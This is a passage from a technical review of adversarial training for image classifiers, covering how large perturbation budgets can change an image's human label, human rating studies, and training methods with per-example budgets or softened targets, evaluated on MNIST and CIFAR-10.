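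Walter and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in language models under automated jailbreaks, where the loss measures how far the model is from giving a specified harmful reply. For Vicuna, the loss surface became sharper and then slowly flatter. For Llama 2, it stayed comparatively sharp on average, although some prompts reached flatter areas. They suspect that being able to change only one token at a time made the attacks too weak to go further.

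Adversarial training can greatly widen the region of nearly constant loss around inputs without flattening the minimum in the weights. The clearest example comes from Walter and colleagues, who compared an ordinary ResNet with one adversarially trained at a budget of 8/255. The region was about 20 times as wide for the adversarially trained network. The trace of the Hessian, which measures sharpness in the weights, was similar in both, at about 1.0 for the adversarially trained network and 0.6 for the ordinary one. Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lower confidence.

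## Whether images inside the larger ball keep their human label

Adversarial training treats the label of the original image as correct for every image inside the perturbation ball. If some of those images would look like a different class to a person, the network is trained to give wrong answers for them, and a network that meets the training objective predicts the original label over too wide a region. Robust accuracy can't reveal this error, because it also scores the network's predictions on attacked images against the original label. To find the error, researchers have to show people the perturbed images and ask what they see.

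### Redrawing digits within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images from MNIST digits without using a network. For each test digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of another class to find the version closest to the test digit. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards that version, by at most the budget. For example, it moved a 1 only towards a 7 or a 4, because those pairs gave more convincing results. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits.

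Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A perturbation counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters gave the digit the same new label. All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling can't explain the new labels.

| How the perturbation was made | Digits with a new label at 0.3 | Digits with a new label at 0.4 |
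|---|---|---|
| By the program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

Adversarial training assumes that every image inside the ball keeps the human label of the image at its center. At the standard MNIST budget of 0.3, this assumption already fails for a sizeable minority of digits, and at 0.4 it fails for most. Distances between images in the dataset are a poor guide to whether the assumption holds, because MNIST contains no digits like the redrawn ones.

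The program's success rates may be somewhat too high. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, also gives 21% at a budget of 0.3. But it reports that the raters agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 digits and on the old label for 74. The 21% probably includes digits whose most common label changed without reaching 70% agreement.

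### How networks label the redrawn digits

Tramèr and colleagues then gave several networks the digits whose human label had changed and counted how often each network's prediction matched the new label.

| Network | Agreement at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust classifier | 0% | 8% |

Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter a network's answer as well. The first column is weak evidence, since it covers only 21 digits and the ordinary network was right on about seven of them. In the earlier tests by Jacobsen and colleagues, a different ordinary network agreed with people on none of the digits changed at 0.3. The second column covers 37 digits and shows a clearer difference.

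Robust MNIST networks in effect round each pixel to black or white, which helps them resist attacks but also makes them miss changes that turn one digit into another. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new stroke at 0.4 on the black background. Rounding at 0.5 restores the original digit exactly, so the changes don't affect the network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues give an example in which a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4 become identical after rounding.

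Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about the redrawn digits. The excess insensitivity extended beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under PGD attacks of size 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on digits redrawn with budgets of 0.3 and above. A network can be too sensitive to PGD attacks and too insensitive to redrawing because PGD searches for the directions that most easily make the network err, while the redrawn digits follow directions that matter to people.

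A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't ensure that a network's labels match people's. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a network with a valid proof that, for 87% of MNIST test images, it gives the original label under any perturbation up to 0.4. The proof doesn't cover whether people would still give the perturbed image that label. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96 times but matched people's label only 63 times. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's label 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

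### Why test accuracy does not fall

Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a network that is wrong on so many redrawn digits can still be accurate on ordinary ones. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is always +1 or −1. Its sign matches the label only slightly more than half the time in the world at large, but in, say, 99% of cases in a tidied-up dataset.

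A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% accuracy on this dataset, and it keeps that accuracy under every max-norm perturbation below 1. But a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker flip the first feature, and with it the true label. At a budget of 0.99, the classifier has 99% robust accuracy, yet an attacker can make it disagree with the true label on every example it gets right.

MNIST has features of this kind. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8 in the dataset, and perturbations of 0.4 barely affect it, although nobody would define an 8 by that number.

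The model suggests that varying the irrelevant features during training would partly fix the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before attacking them, the trained networks' labels matched people's more often, although networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the budget grew, which is expected if some of the attacked images really have changed class.

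### Why one distance cannot suit every image

A smaller budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the smallest perturbation that turns a particular digit into a different one has size 0.3, while a pattern of noise of size 0.35 leaves the digit perfectly readable. No single budget then ensures that a network classifies both images correctly. A network trained at 0.25 may still misclassify the noisy digit, while one that is robust at 0.4 classifies it correctly but must misclassify the altered digit.

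A fixed budget would work only if every image with the same human label as the original were closer to it than every image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure with this property is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure and one example of each class, any image could be labeled by the class of its nearest example.

The size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether a photograph keeps its human label. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph in which a change of Euclidean length 23.2 replaces a tennis ball with a strawberry, while a change of length 24.3 is almost invisible. The same will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels. In the CIFAR-10 images of Paiton and colleagues, a change of length 1.12 makes a ship look like a car at first glance, while a horse is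 still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

#### Contrast

The safe distance also varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs are. Addepalli and colleagues propose that contrast is an important cause of this variation in colour images.

Suppose an object is 30 levels brighter than its background. An attacker with a max-norm budget of 16 levels can make the object disappear by darkening it by 15 levels and brightening the background by 15. The same budget also lets the attacker draw a faint outline of something else. If the object is 150 levels brighter, the attacker can reduce the difference only to 118, and the object stays obvious.

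Addepalli and colleagues compared attacked images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At 16/255 and 24/255, the low-contrast examples looked like another class, while the high-contrast ones still looked like their own. Addepalli and colleagues set the limit for imperceptible changes at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for SVHN, because many SVHN images have low contrast. They present the role of contrast as a hypothesis, supported by example images without ratings. These examples fit the arithmetic well but don't show how many images change class at a given budget.

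### Why attacks on robust networks resemble another class

At a perturbation budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, whether an image keeps its appearance depends largely on how the attacker made the perturbation. Addepalli and colleagues compared three kinds of attack. Gradient attacks on an ordinarily trained network added what looked like noise and left the object unchanged. Square Attack on a robust network added coloured patches but left the object easy to recognise. Gradient attacks on a robust network made images look partly like another class, and at 24/255 and 32/255 they often changed the class completely.

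A model with two kinds of feature explains the difference. One strong feature, which stands for what a person sees, is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of examples. Each of 900 weak features has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. An ordinary classifier can average the weak features and be right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.2 can reverse the means of all the weak features, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. This attack leaves the strong feature unchanged, so a person would still see the same class.

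A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature. The classifier is then right only 90% of the time, but to fool it an attacker has to change that feature by at least 1, which changes what a person sees. The gradient of a robust network therefore points towards changes that are meaningful to people, and an attack that follows it far enough produces an image that looks like another class.

Shaeiri and colleagues found signs that a larger training budget strengthens this effect. They compared an MNIST network trained at 0.3 with one they had trained further at 0.4. The second network's loss gradients were more compact and concentrated on the digit. Attacks with a budget of 0.45 obscured the digit for both networks, but the attack on the second network erased it more precisely. They explain that a larger budget leaves fewer fragile features for the network to use. The published comparison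 shows only two digits, so it is more an illustration of the idea than a test.

PGD builds its training images from the gradients of the network being trained, so as the network becomes more robust, those images are more likely to change class while keeping their original label.

Addepalli and colleagues avoided this by adding a penalty to the attack based on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. With a suitable weight on the penalty, attacks at 16/255 and above produced images that resembled the originals, and the network still misclassified many of them. LPIPS distinguished attacks that changed the human label from those that preserved it when it was computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with an ordinarily trained one, as in earlier work. This is further evidence that the features of robust networks are closer to the ones people use.

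### What people see in attacked photographs

Several studies have asked people about photographs perturbed using robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small perturbations made with ordinary networks hardly affected the categories people reported, as expected. Perturbations of similar size made with robust networks strongly affected people's answers and could steer them towards a chosen category. This supports the two-feature explanation with evidence from human responses instead of example pictures.

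On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after an attack at 8/255. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Using answers from people and GPT-4, the researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning the original label no longer clearly applied. These make up 28% of the network's errors and about 7% of the whole test set.

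The paper estimates that people would label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly, which implies about 64% on the 2,629 that fooled the network. The estimate assumes that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371, so it is probably slightly too high. The 90.46% figure is close to the level at which the paper's scaling trend for robust accuracy flattens out. If the agreement is not a coincidence, much of the remaining error at that level comes from images that people would no longer give their original label.

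These results conflict with the view that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible on CIFAR-10. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also reports that people detected attacks poorly at small budgets and much better at 8/255. However, detecting an attack doesn't mean giving the image a new label, and most of the detected images may still be easy to classify.

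*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) goes further and questions whether every changed prediction at 8/255 should count as a failure. At a lecture, participants saw attacked images and chose from a short list of classes. They chose the attack's target class, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. This result points the same way as the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, but it deserves much less weight because the demonstration was informal and a short list makes agreement easier.

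Evidence from human raters is scarce for budgets above 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues (2018), who found that perturbations of 25/255 could reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. They also mention a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain.

### Paths of constant confidence

A network's wrongly insensitive region can also extend far outside the perturbation ball. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a method that starts from one photograph, such as a goose, and moves towards a photograph of another class, such as a dog, while the network remains confident that it sees a goose. Each step is

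new x = x + 0.01 · (Δ − the part of Δ along g) + a small step that raises confidence

where Δ is the difference between the dog photograph and the current image, and g is the gradient of the loss. Moving at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged over a short distance. An ImageNet photograph in these tests has 150,528 colour values, so giving up one direction per step barely slows the approach. After up to 400 steps, the image looks like the dog and the network still calls it a goose.

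They ran this on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each. They also measured the network's confidence in the original class along the straight line from the original photograph to each final image, and across triangles whose corners were the original and two final images. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. Both robust networks had been trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

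| Network | Largest colour difference from the target | Confidence at the original | Average confidence on the lines | Average confidence in the triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 has this insensitivity too, so adversarial training did not create it. The ordinary model's final images differ from the dog photograph by at most about 12 colour levels, so they are in effect adversarial examples of the dog. With the robust ResNet-50, the images that get the wrong label stay further from real photographs of other classes. The robust model's final images differ from the target by 0.75 in at least one colour value, and some contain visible traces of the original, although the typical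 difference is about 7 levels.

In the triangles between the lines, the robust ResNet-50 is less sensitive than the ordinary one. Its average confidence there is 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary network, even though it starts from a lower confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse at distances far beyond the training budget. The robust DeiT-S is a partial exception, because its confidence in the triangles is lower than that of the ordinary DeiT-S and its final images show more visible traces of the original.

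Some of this confidence is justified, however, because the triangles consist of blends, and a blend that is mostly goose deserves the label "goose". Balasubramanian and colleagues had no raters label the blends or the final images, and relied instead on measures of image similarity and their own inspection.

On CIFAR-10, the share of the triangles in which confidence stayed within 0.1 of its starting value was 81% for an ordinary network and over 99% for three networks trained at 8/255. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the robust networks started with a confidence of only 0.63 to 0.75, so their threshold was lower. Their average confidence in the triangles was 0.79 to 0.89, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.86. Each comparison involves a single training budget, so none shows whether a larger budget extends the insensitive region.

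### How much of a wide valley is correct

Whether MNIST images keep their human label depends strongly on the budget. A network that gives one label throughout the ball is wrong somewhere in it for roughly 14% to 26% of digits at a budget of 0.3, and for about 88% at 0.4. These are minimum figures, because a more skilful attempt to change the human label might have succeeded on more digits. Within each ball, though, the share of images the network gets wrong is probably tiny, because only perturbations that make the image look like another digit change the label, and a random pattern has almost no chance of doing so. Most of the extra width gained at 0.4 is therefore correct, but the network is wrong on the images that people would read as a different digit.

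The human tests on photographs provide little evidence about wrong insensitivity, where a network keeps its answer even though the human label has changed. An attack searches for inputs where the network's answer changes, so it does not look for these errors. On the 727 invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues, the network changed its answer with some justification. Those images show that robust accuracy at 8/255 understates the network's robustness by a few points.

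The plain PGD network that Addepalli and colleagues trained with a budget of 16/255 was about 6 points more accurate under Square Attack than under the gradient attack at that budget. If Square Attack leaves the human label intact, as their pictures suggest, then label changes can account for at most those 6 points of the network's errors under the gradient attack, and the other errors, on about 68% of test images, are real. For most CIFAR-10 images at this budget, the region where the network predicts the correct class is then still too narrow in at least one direction that leaves the human label unchanged.

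The same network may also be too insensitive in other directions, and nobody has measured how often. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied the standard methods for measuring human perception to large perturbations under which a model keeps its label, and that whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to this setting is an open question. The MNIST results suggest that adversarial training increases this insensitivity. Testing this on photographs would require perturbations designed to change what people see, generated without using the network, at several budgets.

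## Experiments that vary the budget or the target label

Large budgets may reduce clean accuracy because a single budget doesn't suit every image, or because some images in the larger ball should have a different label. Training methods that vary the budget or the target label can test these explanations. If the uniform budget is the cause, giving some examples a smaller one should recover clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. Softening the target label for strongly attacked images should do the same if the cause is wrong labels.

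### Budgets that grow with each example

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two classes of points in a plane. A straight line separates the classes with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the same boundary as ordinary training. With a budget of 4, the ball around the closest point reaches 2.25 past the line. Training can't protect every point, so it leaves some unprotected, and the boundary becomes distorted. This doesn't happen with every dataset. Between two equal Gaussian clouds, for instance, the halfway boundary remains the best one until the Euclidean budget reaches half the distance between their centres.

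Their CIFAR-10 measurements suggest a different problem, that training with a larger budget can make a network generalise worse. They trained a VGG-16 network at max-norm budgets of 0.01 and 0.03 (about 2.6 and 7.7 colour levels) and attacked both versions at 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% in both cases, but on test images it was 69.8% after training at the smaller budget and 66.0% after training at the larger one.

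Cheng and colleagues' customised adversarial training starts every example with a budget of zero. Each time an example comes up, the trainer attacks it with its current budget plus 0.005 (about 1.3/255). The example keeps the larger budget only if the attack fails, and no budget may exceed 8/255. The same attack also supplies the training image, so the method takes hardly any extra time.

The method also changes the target label, on the grounds that a network should be less certain about an image that has moved towards the boundary. For an example with budget ε, the target is

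(1 − 10ε) · correct label + 10ε · random class probabilities

At 8/255, the correct class has an average target probability of about 0.72.

A WideResNet trained this way had 93.5% clean accuracy and 73.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 52.7% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The 73.4% is probably far too high. Accuracy fell to 61.9% when the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss, a typical sign of gradient masking. A second version, whose training included that loss, kept 71.7% under the same attack. For comparison, the vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained without synthetic images in 2025 reached only 56.9% under PGD. Cheng and colleagues found that 500 PGD steps lowered a VGG-16's accuracy by only about 2 points, but extra steps don't strengthen the attack much if its gradients are misleading.

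Cheng and colleagues' ablation on VGG-16 is more informative about the causal claim. Neither a separate budget for each example nor softened labels raised robust accuracy much alone. An earlier method by Balaji and colleagues (2019) adapts only the budgets. In results that Cheng and colleagues collected from other papers, its clean accuracy was 91.3%, about 4 points higher than plain adversarial training, and its accuracy under PGD was 48.5%, about 4 points lower. This looks like the ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, although the papers used different attack settings.

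### Max-margin training

Ding and colleagues make the margin itself the training objective. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, minimises

Σ max(0, d − margin) over correctly classified examples + β · Σ loss over misclassified examples

where d is a cap beyond which a wider margin earns nothing, and β weights the two parts. The difficulty is that the margin depends on where the boundary lies, which changes with the weights. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. The method therefore amounts to adversarial training in which each example's budget is its own current margin.

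For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Train on misclassified images without attacking them.
2. Attack each correctly classified image with PGD, using the budget stored from its last visit, and search along the attack direction for the point where the label changes.
3. Store the distance to that point as the image's new budget.
4. If the distance is below the cap, train on the boundary point.

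For each correctly classified image, the training objective also includes the loss on the unattacked image, at half the weight of the loss at the boundary point. Without this term, the loss around the images became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a combination of PGD attacks, some generated on the network being tested and some on the other networks in the study.

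| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Plain PGD, 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Max-margin, cap of 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Max-margin, cap of 20/255 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% |
| Max-margin, cap of 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

Max-margin training with the largest cap has 15.5 points more clean accuracy than plain training at 16/255, and about 4 points less robust accuracy at 16/255. A cap of 32/255 does little harm because each image's budget grows only as fast as its margin. Plain training with a fixed budget of 24/255 left the network at 10.9% clean accuracy, which is close to guessing.

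These results support the idea that using the same large budget for every image lowers clean accuracy unnecessarily. But TRADES, which also uses one budget for every image, does about as well at 16/255 and almost 6 points better at 8/255. Much of the improvement over plain PGD training therefore doesn't require individual budgets.

Ding and colleagues also tracked the Euclidean margins of 500 training images. They compared max-margin training with a cap of 3.0 against plain training with a fixed budget of 2.5, five times the usual Euclidean budget. After training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under the fixed budget, compared with 20.4% under max-margin training. Some margins under the fixed budget had grown beyond 2.5. This is direct evidence that a large fixed budget widens the regions around easy images and leaves many hard ones at the boundary. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023)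 also considered it unclear whether robust training widens the margin of every vulnerable point. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, they proposed measuring how fast the boundary moves relative to each point.

### Smaller budgets near the boundary

A more direct test changes the budget for one group of images and leaves the rest of training unchanged. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a standard budget of 8/255. It defined boundary images as correctly classified images for which an attack of 0.8/255 could change the predicted label. Reducing the budget for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable reduced budget raised clean accuracy. Reducing the budget for all the other images made the network much less robust.

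The boundary group is probably small. In Addepalli and colleagues' plain PGD network, 32% of test images had margins between zero and 8/255. If those margins were evenly spread, about 3% of images would lie within 0.8/255 of the boundary. Their small influence on robust accuracy is therefore unsurprising, particularly as most of them would fail an 8/255 attack anyway.

Liang and colleagues' moderate-margin training leaves misclassified images unattacked and sorts the rest into three groups by margin, each with its own budget. The budget is the group's largest margin for the 40% of images closest to the boundary, its average margin for the next 30%, and its smallest margin for the furthest 30%. Measuring every margin is slow, so in practice they sorted images by the network's highest class score and used budgets of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255.

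They then raised the budget for the group closest to the boundary from 3/255 to 7/255, which changed robust accuracy under PGD only from 55.2% to 55.7%, and clean accuracy from 85.2% to 84.8%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result. When Liang and colleagues enlarged the group by doubling the score below which an image got the smallest budget, clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 87.7% and robust accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.1%. So a smaller budget for the images nearest the boundary barely lowers robust accuracy, but extending it to many more images brings back the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

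The full method had 85.3% clean accuracy and 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 83.5% and 47.7% for plain adversarial training. These gains can't be attributed to the individual budgets alone, because the method also uses a loss that rewards a larger lead for the correct class and trains the network to match a teacher network's scores on clean images. The teacher had been trained at 6/255, so it was less robust and more accurate than a network trained at 8/255.

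### Excess margin

The boundary can also be further from an image than the budget requires. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin along certain attack directions more than robustness requires, and they link this excess to the loss of clean accuracy.

They illustrate it with a small three-dimensional problem, which Yi, Lai and Li (2026) later reused in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*. Two classes form noisy concentric rings, one inside the other, at different heights. A network with standard training can separate them by height, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 56% robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 77% but lowered clean accuracy to 92%. The network no longer used height, although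 height identifies the class perfectly on clean data. Its margin in the vertical direction had become unbounded, meaning that no change of height would alter the predicted label.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli correct this with helper examples, which are perturbed images deliberately given a wrong label with the help of an ordinarily trained network. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the boundary has moved 20 levels away along the attack direction. A helper example 16 levels away, labelled as the neighbouring class, pulls the boundary back to somewhere between 8 and 16. Training still requires the network to withstand every attack within the budget, but it no longer favours moving the boundary much further out.

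Liang and colleagues reran this method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), on a ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 83.5% | 47.7% | 92.5% | 50.1% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 48.3% | 91.3% | 53.4% |
| HAT | 86.0% | 47.3% | 92.9% | 51.1% |
| Moderate-margin | 85.3% | 48.5% | 93.5% | 52.1% |

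The SVHN networks were a close variant, PreActResNet-18. The fairest baseline for HAT is TRADES, since *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT as TRADES with an additional regularisation term. On CIFAR-10, adding that term raised clean accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by one point. The trade-off was worse on SVHN, where clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.4.

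The CIFAR-10 result is some of the better evidence that too much width reduces clean accuracy. HAT keeps the same budget for every image, so the result supports a narrower claim, that at 8/255 a good part of the loss seems to come from regions that extend past the budget in some directions. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report a similar benefit from helper examples, which they obtain with little extra computation while generating the ordinary attacks. Adding these examples to existing methods against overfitting raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

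#### Perturbations that leave the image manifold

Yi and colleagues choose the budget according to the direction of the attack. Natural images lie on the image manifold, a small, curved part of the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation can run along the manifold or point away from it. Yi and colleagues argue that training on perturbations that mostly point away distorts the decision boundary for little benefit.

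The method, called TART, first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Small changes to the compressed version of an image show which directions run along the manifold. During training, TART attacks every image at 8/255 and measures how much of each perturbation lies along those directions. The model then trains on the attacked versions of the half of the batch where this component is larger, and on clean versions of the other half.

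On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.9% to 36.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, clean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change under AutoAttack. The method achieved this even though it left half the images in every batch unattacked. However, the CIFAR-10 baseline is unusually weak. A plain PGD network of similar size in the tests of Wang and colleagues had 51.0% under AutoAttack. Yi and colleagues trained all their networks without random cropping and flipping, because the method stores the manifold directions in advance. A method that limits overfitting could look better against this weaker baseline than it would in a standard training run.

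Yi and colleagues tested TART's choice of direction on artificial data, using points on a hemisphere so that the manifold was known exactly. They compared TART with a reversed rule that attacked the points TART would not attack. With 100 dimensions, four classes and a budget of 0.03, TART had 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed rule. TART did better on both measures in every setting they tried, which supports its choice of direction.

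### Individual budgets under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues compiled results for many of these methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Their table also includes two methods that take the opposite approach, GAIRAT and MAIL, which give images near the boundary more weight in training.

| Method | Treatment of images near the boundary | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | Same as the others | 56.6% | 25.0% |
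| Max-margin | Smaller budget | 60.6% | 18.4% |
| HAT | Helper examples limit the margin | 59.2% | 23.8% |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 58.4% | 17.5% |
| MAIL | More weight | 60.7% | 22.4% |
| Robust alignment | Smaller budget, plus a consistency term | 58.5% | 25.7% |

Max-margin training gains 4 points of clean accuracy but loses more than 6 points of robust accuracy, a much worse tradeoff than the PGD tests of Ding and colleagues suggested. GAIRAT and MAIL, which start from the opposite premise, show the same pattern, so the benchmark results don't show which treatment is right.

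Differences of one or two points between methods also mean little when the numbers come from different papers, because results for the same method can vary by much more. A second comparison by Wang and colleagues, on PreActResNet-18, lists MAIL at 46.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 14 points below the figure in the table.

The robust alignment method of Wang and colleagues is the only one in the table that improves on plain training in both columns. It reduces the budget for boundary images and also adds a term that encourages consistent predictions on blends of two attacked versions of the same image. The added term may account for some or all of the improvement.

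Better data has recovered much more clean accuracy than any of these methods. Synthetic images from Wu and colleagues raised it by about 17 points with the budget still at 8/255 for every image, so a uniform budget can't be the main reason for low clean accuracy at 8/255. The case for individual budgets may be stronger at 16/255 and above, where the range of suitable widths is wider.

### Oracle-aligned training

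Addepalli and colleagues developed oracle-aligned adversarial training ("oracle" is their word for a human labeller) for a budget of 16/255. The method tests whether wrong labels are part of the problem. It builds on AWP and changes both the budget and the target during training.

The budget rises from 4/255 to 16/255 during training. Until it reaches 12/255, three quarters of the way through, the target for every attacked image is the network's prediction on the clean image. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes up to 12/255 as imperceptible. Once the budget passes that size, the method alternates between two kinds of batch.

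In one kind, the attack includes the LPIPS penalty, so the attacked image should still look like its original class. The target remains the prediction on the clean image. In the other kind, there is no such penalty, and the attacked image may have started to look like another class. The target is then a blend,

α · prediction on the clean image + (1 − α) · prediction on a strongly attacked image

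where the strong attack has a budget of at least 16/255. Suppose the network gives a clean frog probabilities of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.06 for "deer", and a strongly attacked version 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.6 for "frog" and 0.33 for "deer". The network may become less sure that it sees a frog, while plain PGD training would insist on the original label.

The method uses the network's own prediction on each attacked image in place of a human label. This assumes that a robust network changes its answer roughly where people would. If the network is wrong about an attacked image, the blended target penalizes the mistake less than a human label would.

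The table compares the method with AWP on CIFAR-10. The last column combines Square Attack with Ray-S, another attack that doesn't use gradients. Addepalli and colleagues chose these two because they usually leave the human label unchanged.

| Network and method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 | Square and Ray-S at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.2% | 27.2% |
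| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 22.1% | 29.6% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 23.1% | 30.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10, oracle-aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 26.6% | 35.3% |

Addepalli and colleagues trained the AWP networks in this comparison at the standard budget of 8/255 because AWP did worse on every measure when trained at 16/255. Oracle-aligned training uses twice that budget without losing clean accuracy, and gains 3.5 points under AutoAttack at 16/255 on the larger network. It also did better than AWP at the other training budgets of 8/255 and above that they tried.

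#### What the label treatment contributes

Addepalli and colleagues removed the two label-related components from the ResNet-18 version, first separately and then together:

| Version | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| No LPIPS penalty | 78.5% | 50.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| No blended target | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% | 31.2% |
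| Neither | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |

Together, the components raise clean accuracy by 3.1 points and accuracy at 8/255 by 0.9 points, but they lower accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 2.2 points. On CIFAR-100, they raise clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lower accuracy at 16/255 by 0.9 points.

Some of that fall may be desirable. If an attacked image of a frog looks like a deer, the test still counts a network as wrong for classifying it as a deer. Accuracy under Square Attack, which mostly preserves the human label, falls by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, less than half the fall under GAMA. The method's advantage over AWP is also greater on high-contrast images, which are more likely to keep their human label under a large perturbation. Both results are consistent with the wrong-label explanation, but the differences are small and no raters checked the images.

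The rising budget seems to matter more than the label components. Without them, it raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points over a fixed budget of 16/255, almost two thirds of the full method's 8.6-point gain over the same baseline.

#### Other differences from the baselines

The method includes several improvements unrelated to labels. It averages the weights over recent updates, uses AutoAugment, a stronger data augmentation scheme, in some runs, and doubles the image perturbation in AWP's weight-shifting step. Removing only the doubling lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy under GAMA at 8/255 by 0.9 points.

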